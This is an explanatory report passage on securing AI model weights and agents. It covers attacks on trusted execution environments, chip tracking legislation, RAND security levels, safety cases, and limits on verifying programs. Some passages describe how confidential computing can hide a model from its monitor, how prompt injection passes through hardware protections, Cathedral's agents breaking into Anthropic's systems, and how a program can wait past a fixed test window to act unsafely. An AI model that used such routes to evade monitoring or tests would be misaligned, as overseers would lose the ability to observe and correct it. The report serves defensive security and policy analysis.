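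In June 2026, Apple extended the service to data centres it does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud that combines Intel's TDX, Google's Titan security chip and Nvidia GPUs, which Nvidia identifies as Blackwell models. Apple keeps a ledger of every machine in this fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation based on root keys from at least two independent vendors, so forging one vendor's reports would not be enough to pass. Apple said it would phase in all the protections over a summer preview period.

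### What the hardware promises against each threat

The same hardware gives the coding agent's owner very different amounts of protection, depending on the attacker.

| Threat | What a trusted execution environment promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | A thief who copies the disk or takes over the host's operating system gets only encrypted data | Bugs in the software inside the environment; staff who can approve software or release keys |
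| Prompt injection | Nothing | Planted text reaches the model with everything else it reads |
| A model acting outside its task | Nothing | Harmful code changes; data sent over permitted connections |
| The owner of the machine | The provider's software and remote administrators cannot read protected memory | Physical attacks; the provider can also switch the machine off |

A trusted execution environment that works perfectly will encrypt a harmful code change on its way to the programmer just as it encrypts a good one. Hardware can limit how much a model outputs, as the caps in the draft standard for Security Level 5 do, but a trusted execution environment doesn't do this either.

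Confidential computing can also make supervision harder. Guillotine depends on a hypervisor that can pause the model and examine its memory, whereas confidential computing is designed to prevent a hypervisor from doing so. A provider that rents out protected machines can watch their network traffic and cut their power, but it cannot see what a model is doing inside one. The company would have to put its monitor inside the environment, or in a second protected virtual machine that the agent cannot reach.

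### Findings from attackers with physical access

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three sets of attacks on these environments: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to a server. The Hacker News (2025) reported the cost of the equipment for WireTap and Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported it for TEE.fail.

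| Finding | Promise broken | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Secrecy of data in Intel's SGX, including keys that sign attestation reports | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Secrecy and integrity of memory in SGX; integrity and attestation in AMD's SEV-SNP | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of cryptographic keys in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP on newer servers; attestation of Nvidia GPUs | Under $1,000 |

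TEE.fail matters most for AI. The researchers obtained keys that let them run AI workloads without protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. The risk extends well beyond the server the attacker tampered with, because a remote customer who accepts any valid report could give an attacker the key to its weights even if nobody has broken into the provider's data centre.

The chip makers replied that they had never promised to resist such attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The Hacker News reported that Intel, AMD and Arm had all taken the same position on Battering RAM. In a notice updated the day before its statement on TEE.fail, Intel (2025) noted that it had described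 the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and that an integrity mode on its newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers broke no formal promise, because they had excluded physical attacks in writing. But customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid trusting the provider, whose technicians can touch the machine. The guarantee of secrecy from the machine's owner therefore covers only the owner's software, and the company needs another reason to trust the people in the building.

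A well-guarded data centre provides part of that reason. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, which manufacturers can fix only by changing the hardware. It notes that both attacks require physical access to the machine, and proposes that the organisation running a machine endorse it, so that customers can tell a processor in a guarded facility from one in an unknown place. Intel similarly advises customers to find out how well a platform's owner protects it, and says that owners can use certificates to show which platforms they control. Apple's ledger of machines serves a similar purpose. These measures should help, but they put the operator back into the trusted computing base, from which the technology was meant to remove it.

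Later attacks did not need physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reported that researchers at ETH Zurich had disclosed a flaw in April 2026 that let a malicious cloud host read and change the protected memory of AMD virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop attacks by a malicious host. AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of processors, and customers depend on their providers to install them.

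In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported that a root secret had been extracted from AMD's older EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. All five steps above depend on nobody learning that secret. New firmware can block the method used to extract it, but can't protect a secret that someone has already copied.

### Hardware that limits use

A confidential processor protects its user from its owner. Some researchers want chips that would also enforce rules on the owner, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. They focus on chips because few companies can make advanced ones, whereas anyone can copy software.

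*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal. It was commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder, and Dalrymple, who also led the work on guaranteed safe AI, is a co-author. The proposal would add a guarantee processor to an AI chip to monitor how the chip is used and enforce agreed rules, and a secure enclosure to protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The design would be open source, so that rival companies or governments could inspect it before relying on it. The rules would be updatable, since nobody knows yet which limits people will agree on. Possible uses include capping training runs, controlling which models a chip may run, and letting an inspector test a model without seeing its weights.

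*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares ways of building this, from firmware changes and devices fitted to existing equipment to new chips. In the interlock design, the guarantee processor has direct access to the data going in and out of the accelerator. This resembles Anderson's reference monitor because the enclosure is meant to prevent tampering, the interlock's position lets it check every transfer, and a separate processor can be simple enough to analyse.

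A chip can enforce some useful rules with only a counter. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and has a licence for 10²¹, it will use up the licence in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The guarantee processor can then stop the chip until someone issues another licence. Counting operations doesn't require any judgement about the program, but enforcing a rule such as "do not train a model that can help build a weapon" does, and that judgement is as hard to make on a chip as in software.

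Tampering is a more serious problem here than in a cloud data centre because the attacker is the chip's owner, who has it in their own building and can work on it for years. The 2025 findings show that processors not designed to withstand tampering by their owners can be defeated for little money. A secure enclosure is meant to provide that protection, but it would have to withstand attacks by governments with far larger budgets than a university laboratory.

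Another risk is that anyone who can update the rules could slow or stop every chip that obeys them. A thief who stole the signing key would gain the same power. Requiring signatures from several parties would reduce this risk but would slow urgent changes. Petrie and colleagues chose to make the rules updatable, which makes the system more useful but increases the risk.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

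A more modest goal would be to know where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that smuggling was taking place, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

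The leading proposal locates a chip by timing its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives after t seconds and signals travel no faster than v, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in mainland China. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* reports that Tim Fist, a former engineer, said the method could identify the country a chip is in.

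A slow network can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the check never confirms a distant chip as nearby, provided that the signing key is still inside the chip. If someone had extracted the key, the timing would locate the key rather than the chip. The check can fail to confirm a chip that is nearby. A late reply may come from a smuggled chip or from a congested cable, and a disconnected chip sends no reply.

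*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged timing checks feasible at a "non-trivial" cost. It expected the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warned that they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET thought the most robust system would combine timing checks with physical inspections, under one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be. Such a system would help with enforcement but fall far short of guaranteeing that no chip reaches China.

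The Chip Security Act would make a mechanism of this kind compulsory. According to Legis1, the bill introduced in May 2025 gave the US Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved the bill by 42 votes to 0. The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows a year and requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". It also lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits. Rehman objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move the evidence first, and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

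By July 2026 the Act was due to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the defence bill text negotiated between the two chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) says the text includes the Act, and relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December, when it was due to go to the House Rules Committee before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

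The chip industry has objected mainly on grounds of feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed chips, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the account from MIT Technology Review, adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says that prototypes already work on H100 chips. It argues that trade associations cannot reasonably demand proof at global scale before allowing anyone to deploy the technology. The supporters seem to have the stronger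 case on feasibility, though a working prototype is little evidence of how the system would fare against determined smugglers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a different worry, that location checks would create new weaknesses in the chips and so endanger the systems that run on them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft it examined prohibits features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft also leaves more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after further study. Even with such a prohibition, engineers would still have to avoid creating vulnerabilities, and every added channel into a chip gives them more code to get right.

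Privacy depends largely on what the chip reports and to whom. A signed reply to a timing message need not include anything about the owner's data or models, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that such checks do not enable government surveillance. But a long record of replies would show where a company keeps its chips and when it moves them. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, mainly to avoid conflicts of interest. This would also keep the raw records from the government and the chip makers.

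Foster wants to go further and require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Reuters reported in 2025 that he planned rules to stop chips without a proper licence from starting up, and he now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require the licence to be verified before the chip could connect. A failed licence check would shut down the chip, whereas a failed location check gives an investigator a lead. An error in the licensing system, or an attack on it, could therefore stop legitimate data centres along with smuggled hardware.

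## The view that security can only raise the attacker's cost

The researchers who defeated commercial confidential processors in 2025 needed at most about $1,000 of equipment. Some security specialists think an estimate of the attacker's cost is the most anyone can truthfully offer for any defence. They argue that a company cannot promise that nobody will ever steal its model weights, but it can make the theft too difficult and expensive for a given kind of attacker.

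The defender has to guard every route to the weights, because a thief needs only one. RAND assumes that capable attackers know some routes that security experts have not discovered.

Simple arithmetic describes the attacker's choice. Suppose that an attack costs C, succeeds with probability p, and yields weights worth V to the attacker. It pays only if

p × V > C

If an attacker valued a model at $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, an attack with a 5% chance of success would be worth up to $3.9 million to them. A defender can lower the chance of success and raise the cost of the attack but has little control over how much the attacker values the model, and a government might value it at far more than its training cost. RAND warns that a state that has already found a software flaw and built the tools to exploit it can use them again for little extra money, so the cost of developing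 an attack from scratch overstates what such an attacker pays.

### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* turned this reasoning into a framework that AI companies and policymakers now use to discuss security. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

RAND's report first defined five classes of attacker, then sorted 38 routes to the weights into nine categories. Attackers had already used nearly all of these routes somewhere. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing people's credentials, undermining access controls, and going around them, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other five are physical entry, attacks specific to AI software, eavesdropping and other unusual access to networks, tampering through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff.

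The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation using that route would succeed against an average technology company. RAND combined the answers into what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" because many experts gave comments or ranges instead of numbers.

RAND assigned each defensive measure to a security level. A measure against a route generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. On eight routes, the three weaker classes of attacker scored 1 and at least one of the two classes of state attacker scored higher, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider those routes.

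Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives examples.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Storage of the weights | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Inside the organisation, with encryption where practical | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Only on servers, never on staff members' own devices | Outside reviews, and rewards for people who report flaws |
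| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | On dedicated machines that staff reach only through restricted software | An elite outside team that sees the designs and code and also plays the insider |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on output | Repeated attempts to get the weights out, and testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies |
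| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network, except for production use | A continuing search for flaws that nobody has reported |

The company that rents a server for its coding agent gets much of SL1 from its cloud provider, which already has a secure building and modern hardware. At SL2, guards admit only authorised people and log visitors. At SL3, staff also sweep the premises for intruders and hidden devices. SL4 bans devices near the equipment, and at SL5 somebody supervises everyone who enters.

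RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each of eight layers failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, all eight would fail together once in 100 million attempts. But if there were a 1% chance that a single flaw or a corrupt administrator could defeat every layer, all eight would fail together at least once in 100 attempts, so adding layers helps much less than keeping them independent.

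### What a level claims

RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, and separately lists the minimum measures that experts thought a system would need. A company can complete a list and still be insecure. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

In the terms used for other guarantees, the bad event is theft of the weights, and the main assumption is that the attacker is no stronger than the stated class. The guarantee's strength is a judgement of likelihood. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. These judgements rest on expert opinion, not on a proof or a random sample of attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels.

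The framework also leaves out attackers who alter or disable a model, and customers who misuse it through their ordinary accounts. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The framework does not determine which level a given model needs.

The scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. If AI gives a small criminal group abilities that only states had before, a system can fall below its security level without anyone changing it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources in this way. Defenders get the same tools, but Nevo thinks they will adopt them more slowly because they have to evaluate and approve them first.

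### A standard for Security Level 5

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the group's first draft standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The June update has 43 controls in 10 families, which supplement a US government catalogue of security controls.

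Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They began with the measures that take longest to prepare, so that a company could later put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

- **Buildings.** Rooms must follow US rules for handling secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, and interlocking doors. Two cleared people must be present at all times. Builders have to plan the shielding from the start.
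- **Hardware.** AI chips must be able to deny the host computer access to their memory, and must resist physical tampering. Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacture, so buyers need to ask for them years ahead. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor to isolate their memory.
- **Staff.** Companies would sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

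The coding agent would have to work very differently under this standard. Its weights would sit in an enclave that runs only tested and signed code and forbids interactive programming. The agent's own code would run on confined machines elsewhere in the network. The agent could not fetch packages through a proxy, because the network has no outside connections. Staff would have to bring packages in through a separate staging area and screen them for planted content. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot stop sophisticated attackers, so prompt injection would remain a threat even under this standard. They count a misbehaving model as a kind of insider, but this first version of the standard has no measures specific to it.

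### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because weights are very large, but an algorithmic insight (a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better) may fit in a few lines of code. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues applied RAND's method to protecting such insights. They counted 44 routes of attack and proposed five levels of security.

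A company can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its insights are spread across source code, documents, messages and the memories of its researchers. Someone could reveal an insight in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that each person learns only what their job requires. If one team knew how the company selected its training data and another knew how it trained the model, a spy in either team would learn only half the method.

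The first two levels mostly extend ordinary business security. The third adds formal classification of secrets and stricter separation of networks. At the top two levels, staff might have to work in isolated facilities and accept restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. These rules would hinder an organisation whose researchers make progress by talking to one another, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which insights justify these restrictions.

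A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, but one who steals insights about how to train a model still needs the data, chips and money to do so. A rival state may have all three, and a company cannot take back what a former employee knows.

### Safety cases

If nobody can prove a whole system secure, somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Safety-critical industries make such judgements with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

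The company with the rented server might start by claiming that a major criminal group is unlikely to steal the weights within a year. It would divide this into smaller claims: the server connects only to the proxy, few people can approve changes, and staff would notice an intrusion in time to stop it. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a proof about the agent framework, a record of who holds which permissions, or the results of a practice attack. A proof can fully support one claim and leave the others as weak as before. The overall argument also fails if its writers have overlooked a route to the weights.

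Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system and specify the conditions in which it will operate. They then usually assess harm from its intended use and not from deliberate attack, which makes the method harder to apply to security. Years of normal flights are good evidence about an aircraft engine, but years of normal traffic reveal much less about what an intruder could do to a server, because an intruder, unlike the weather, looks for weak points.

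OpenAI adopted the idea after its containment failures in the summer of 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that developers did not design.

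According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the argument must cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The review then works like this:

1. A colleague outside the writing of the document produces a dissent report, which looks for gaps and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the argument. Any one of them can veto the run.
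3. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.
4. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once.

OpenAI said it was still putting these rules into practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the same layered approach beyond training, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

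Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases will stop a company when they should. In Westover's view, nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore have to rely on judgement without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and may approve dangerous work. Westover also objects that a safety case for releasing a model can ignore the risk that someone steals the methods used to build it.

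A dissent report should expose careless reasoning, but it cannot remove an incentive that the dissenter and the leadership share. Westover's criticism is strongest when a case depends on predicting how a model will behave. It is weaker against a narrow security claim, such as that a device passes no more than 10 megabytes a day, because an outside engineer can measure that.

### Can anyone keep a file from a leading state?

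Supporters of SL5 accept some risk of theft. One version of the goal is an 80% to 90% chance that a state's top-priority operation would fail to steal the weights over two years. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of keeping the weights secure for ten years would be between 0.8⁵ and 0.9⁵, or about 33% to 59%. This level of protection would be valuable for a model that will be obsolete in two years, but much less so for a secret that has to last.

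Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's report, thinks SL5 is achievable with government help, but wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models without training them, then building full-scale, government-owned data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo expects companies to spend too little on their own, because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind competitors that spent less.

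Sceptics reply that a file in use cannot be completely hidden, because the chips need the weights unencrypted to compute with them, and people have to build, supply and repair the machines. A leading state can bribe or threaten those people, and it has years to find one who will cooperate. RAND itself cites severe breaches at US intelligence agencies and in Iran's nuclear programme, despite their heavy investment in security. Some sceptics conclude that the only reliable protection is not to create the model.

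They also doubt that companies would accept the necessary restrictions. In their experience, organisations that hear what strong security requires often choose something cheaper and treat it as equivalent.

Some of RAND's experts thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which some considered unnecessary or impractical.

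The historical breaches are somewhat weaker evidence than they look. Intelligence agencies have to let many people read short documents, whereas almost nobody needs to read a terabyte of weights, and hardware can limit how fast the weights are copied out. Supporters therefore have a reasonable technical case for protecting weights, but a poor one for protecting insights. However, nobody has built such a facility and tested it against a state, so figures such as 80% are guesses. The doubts about adoption are harder to answer. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research unless they change course.

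### Evidence that a level has been reached

Most public evidence about security levels comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, it assessed them itself and excluded state attackers who target the company specifically. Nevo reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely. These were published commitments, but a company's actual security may be better or worse.

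*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover risk management in general, so a higher score does not show that a company's weights are harder to steal.

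Certification under the draft SL5 standard would not fully solve this problem. Thiergart and colleagues let a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its facilities. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every three months, using methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. These tests would provide much stronger evidence, although the public might never see the results.

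Cathedral, a security start-up, tested Anthropic's defences in October 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reported Cathedral's claim that its agents had broken in within hours. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting, the agents found a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, as part of the company's bug bounty programme. They reached meeting notes, salary details and staff chats about advanced AI models.

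Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access to limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached the weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. Anthropic also disabled the affected third-party business software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

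Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating their importance for national security and breaking some of the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at the Post's request and said Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed it better.

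The test provides no evidence that anyone could have stolen the weights, and the failed attempts on Anthropic's own software count slightly in its favour. But a start-up with far fewer resources than a state reached some chats about advanced models, which is where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would expect to find algorithmic insights. Anthropic says it has found no sign that anyone else used the same flaws. This is only modest reassurance about state attackers, because most of their intrusions go undiscovered for years, according to RAND.

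## Whether the impossibility theorems bind actual AI systems

The theorems of Turing and Rice are undisputed, but people disagree about whether real systems meet their conditions. The theorems concern programs with unlimited memory and rule out a single procedure that judges every such program correctly before it runs. The company's server has limited memory, and the company chooses much of its own software, can tolerate some false alarms, and can step in while a program is running. Each of these differences may let the company avoid the theorems' limits, though some help much more than others.

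### Finite memory

A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs without outside input, it must stop or repeat a state within 2^m steps, and once it repeats a state it loops forever. An observer who watches for 2^m steps therefore knows everything the machine will ever do. Outside input makes the search larger, because the observer has to follow every possible input from every state, but the number of cases is still finite. Questions about what a real machine will do are therefore decidable in principle.

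In practice, computers have far too many possible states to check one by one. Even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, have 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that examined 10^18 states a second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to check them all. A server with a terabyte of memory has 8 × 10^12 bits, and the number of its possible states is about 2.4 trillion digits long.

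Cleverer methods avoid this search for many programs, but *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no method avoids it for all of them. Suppose a checker must decide from a program's text whether the program will perform a forbidden action within T steps. A short program can run the checker on the program's own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early enough for the program to act within T steps, the answer is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend a number of steps roughly proportional to T on this program. For programs with m bits of memory, T is 2^m. Such a checker also needs at least about as much memory as the largest programs it judges.

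The same proof applies to time limits. If the company stops every test script after ten minutes, it can run a script in isolation for that long to find out whether it contacts an unlisted address. Any check of the script's text that is much faster, even in the worst case, must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

### One program instead of all programs

A single program can also be very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so proving this program safe would also prove the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

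But the company has no reason to run that program. It needs a proxy and an agent framework, and it can choose ones designed to be provable, as seL4 and Moon and Varshney's framework were. The impossibility theorems don't prevent the verification of these components. They matter when the company has to judge programs that somebody else chose, such as those its own agent constantly writes.

A security question that is undecidable in general can be decidable for a restricted class of systems. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can tell for every permission system whether a right can leak, but they also found two kinds of system for which such a procedure exists.

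In one case, each command makes only one change to the table of permissions. This is very restrictive, since a program could not create a file and become its owner in one command. *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2013) identifies an error in the original proof of how hard this case is. The proof wrongly treated rights in such systems as if they only accumulated. As far as Tripunitara and Li knew, nobody had reported the error since 1976.

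In the other kind of system, commands cannot create subjects or objects, so the table never grows and a search through all possible tables must end. Suppose the company's agent runs as 5 processes, each with 3 possible rights over each of 20 objects. The table then has 5 × 20 × 3 = 300 yes-or-no entries and, again, about 2 × 10^90 possible states. No known method is efficient in the worst case.

The problem becomes easy if commands are also restricted to adding rights. The company can then keep applying every available command until no new right appears. Each useful command adds at least one right, so this ends after at most 300 additions. There are as many states as before, but the search no longer has to visit most of them, so simplifying a system's structure helps a designer much more than shrinking its memory.

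### Machines that halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this approach to AI. They accept that no procedure can check an arbitrary finished model for a desired property, and propose building models only from parts that have the property, using operations that preserve it.

Melo and colleagues' main example is halting. A neural network without loops performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, however many layers it has. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2^L inputs. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, L is about 17,200, which makes testing them all infeasible. They suggest a method that needs less computation: run a judge function on each output and replace any output that fails with one known to pass. If the model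 and the judge both halt, every released output passes.

An agent can undo this by calling a model in a loop, because the loop may run forever even if each call finishes. Melo and colleagues would therefore add a counter, or build a similar limit into the model, to force the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They answer the objection that real computers are finite anyway by arguing that a system should be small enough to check in practice, with a limit of around 2^80 states rather than 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 states at 10^18 a second would take about two weeks.

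Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes safety decidable only for one fixed system, whereas a self-modifying AI would need a guarantee for whatever it became next. Pérez-Acle's paper contains a counterexample to a broader claim by Melo and colleagues, that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. For any program P, a second program can be written that, on input n, runs P for n steps and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. The second program always halts, but it outputs 0 on every input exactly when P never halts, so no procedure can decide, for every such program, whether it always outputs 0. The claim does hold for inputs of a fixed length, as in a network with a fixed input size.

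For the coding agent, a step counter is easy to add and worth having, but it offers little security because a script can delete the repository in its first second, and a harmful code change can run for years after the agent has stopped. The output filter can be no more reliable than its judge. The company can write a judge that recognises approved addresses, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every planted security hole. Melo and colleagues themselves say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

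### Refusing some safe programs

Rice's theorem does not rule out a check that sometimes refuses safe programs. Pérez-Acle's main theorem concerns how much such a check must miss. In the theorem, a gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in finite time, although finding it may take forever. The table shows which programs the rulebooks can cover completely.

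| Rule | All programs that break it | All programs that obey it |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The differences come from what a finite record of a run can prove. A record can prove that a program has performed the forbidden action, but not that it never will. For the secrecy rule, two outputs that match so far may differ later, and an output that lags behind the other may later match it.

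Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the action. The program is longer than the rulebook's checking code by only a fixed amount, which was less than 950 characters in tests on four simple checkers.

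This matters less than the paper's title suggests, because the company doesn't have to approve every safe program. Let O be the set of programs it needs to run and P the set of all safe programs. It needs a set A that a computer can check, such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

No such A exists if O includes every safe program. If O contains only scripts of a few simple forms, A can be a list of those forms. Linux uses a check of this kind for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. The check admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

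Tests on random programs suggest that the hard cases are rare unless someone looks for them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running the longest programs for only 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among them, while running programs of any length for at least 128 steps missed none. Random instructions are not much like real software, so these percentages don't apply to a coding agent. Attacks are still harder to catch than accidents, because an attacker who knows that a test lasts 128 steps can have the program wait until step 129 to do anything unsafe.

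### Stopping an action without predicting it

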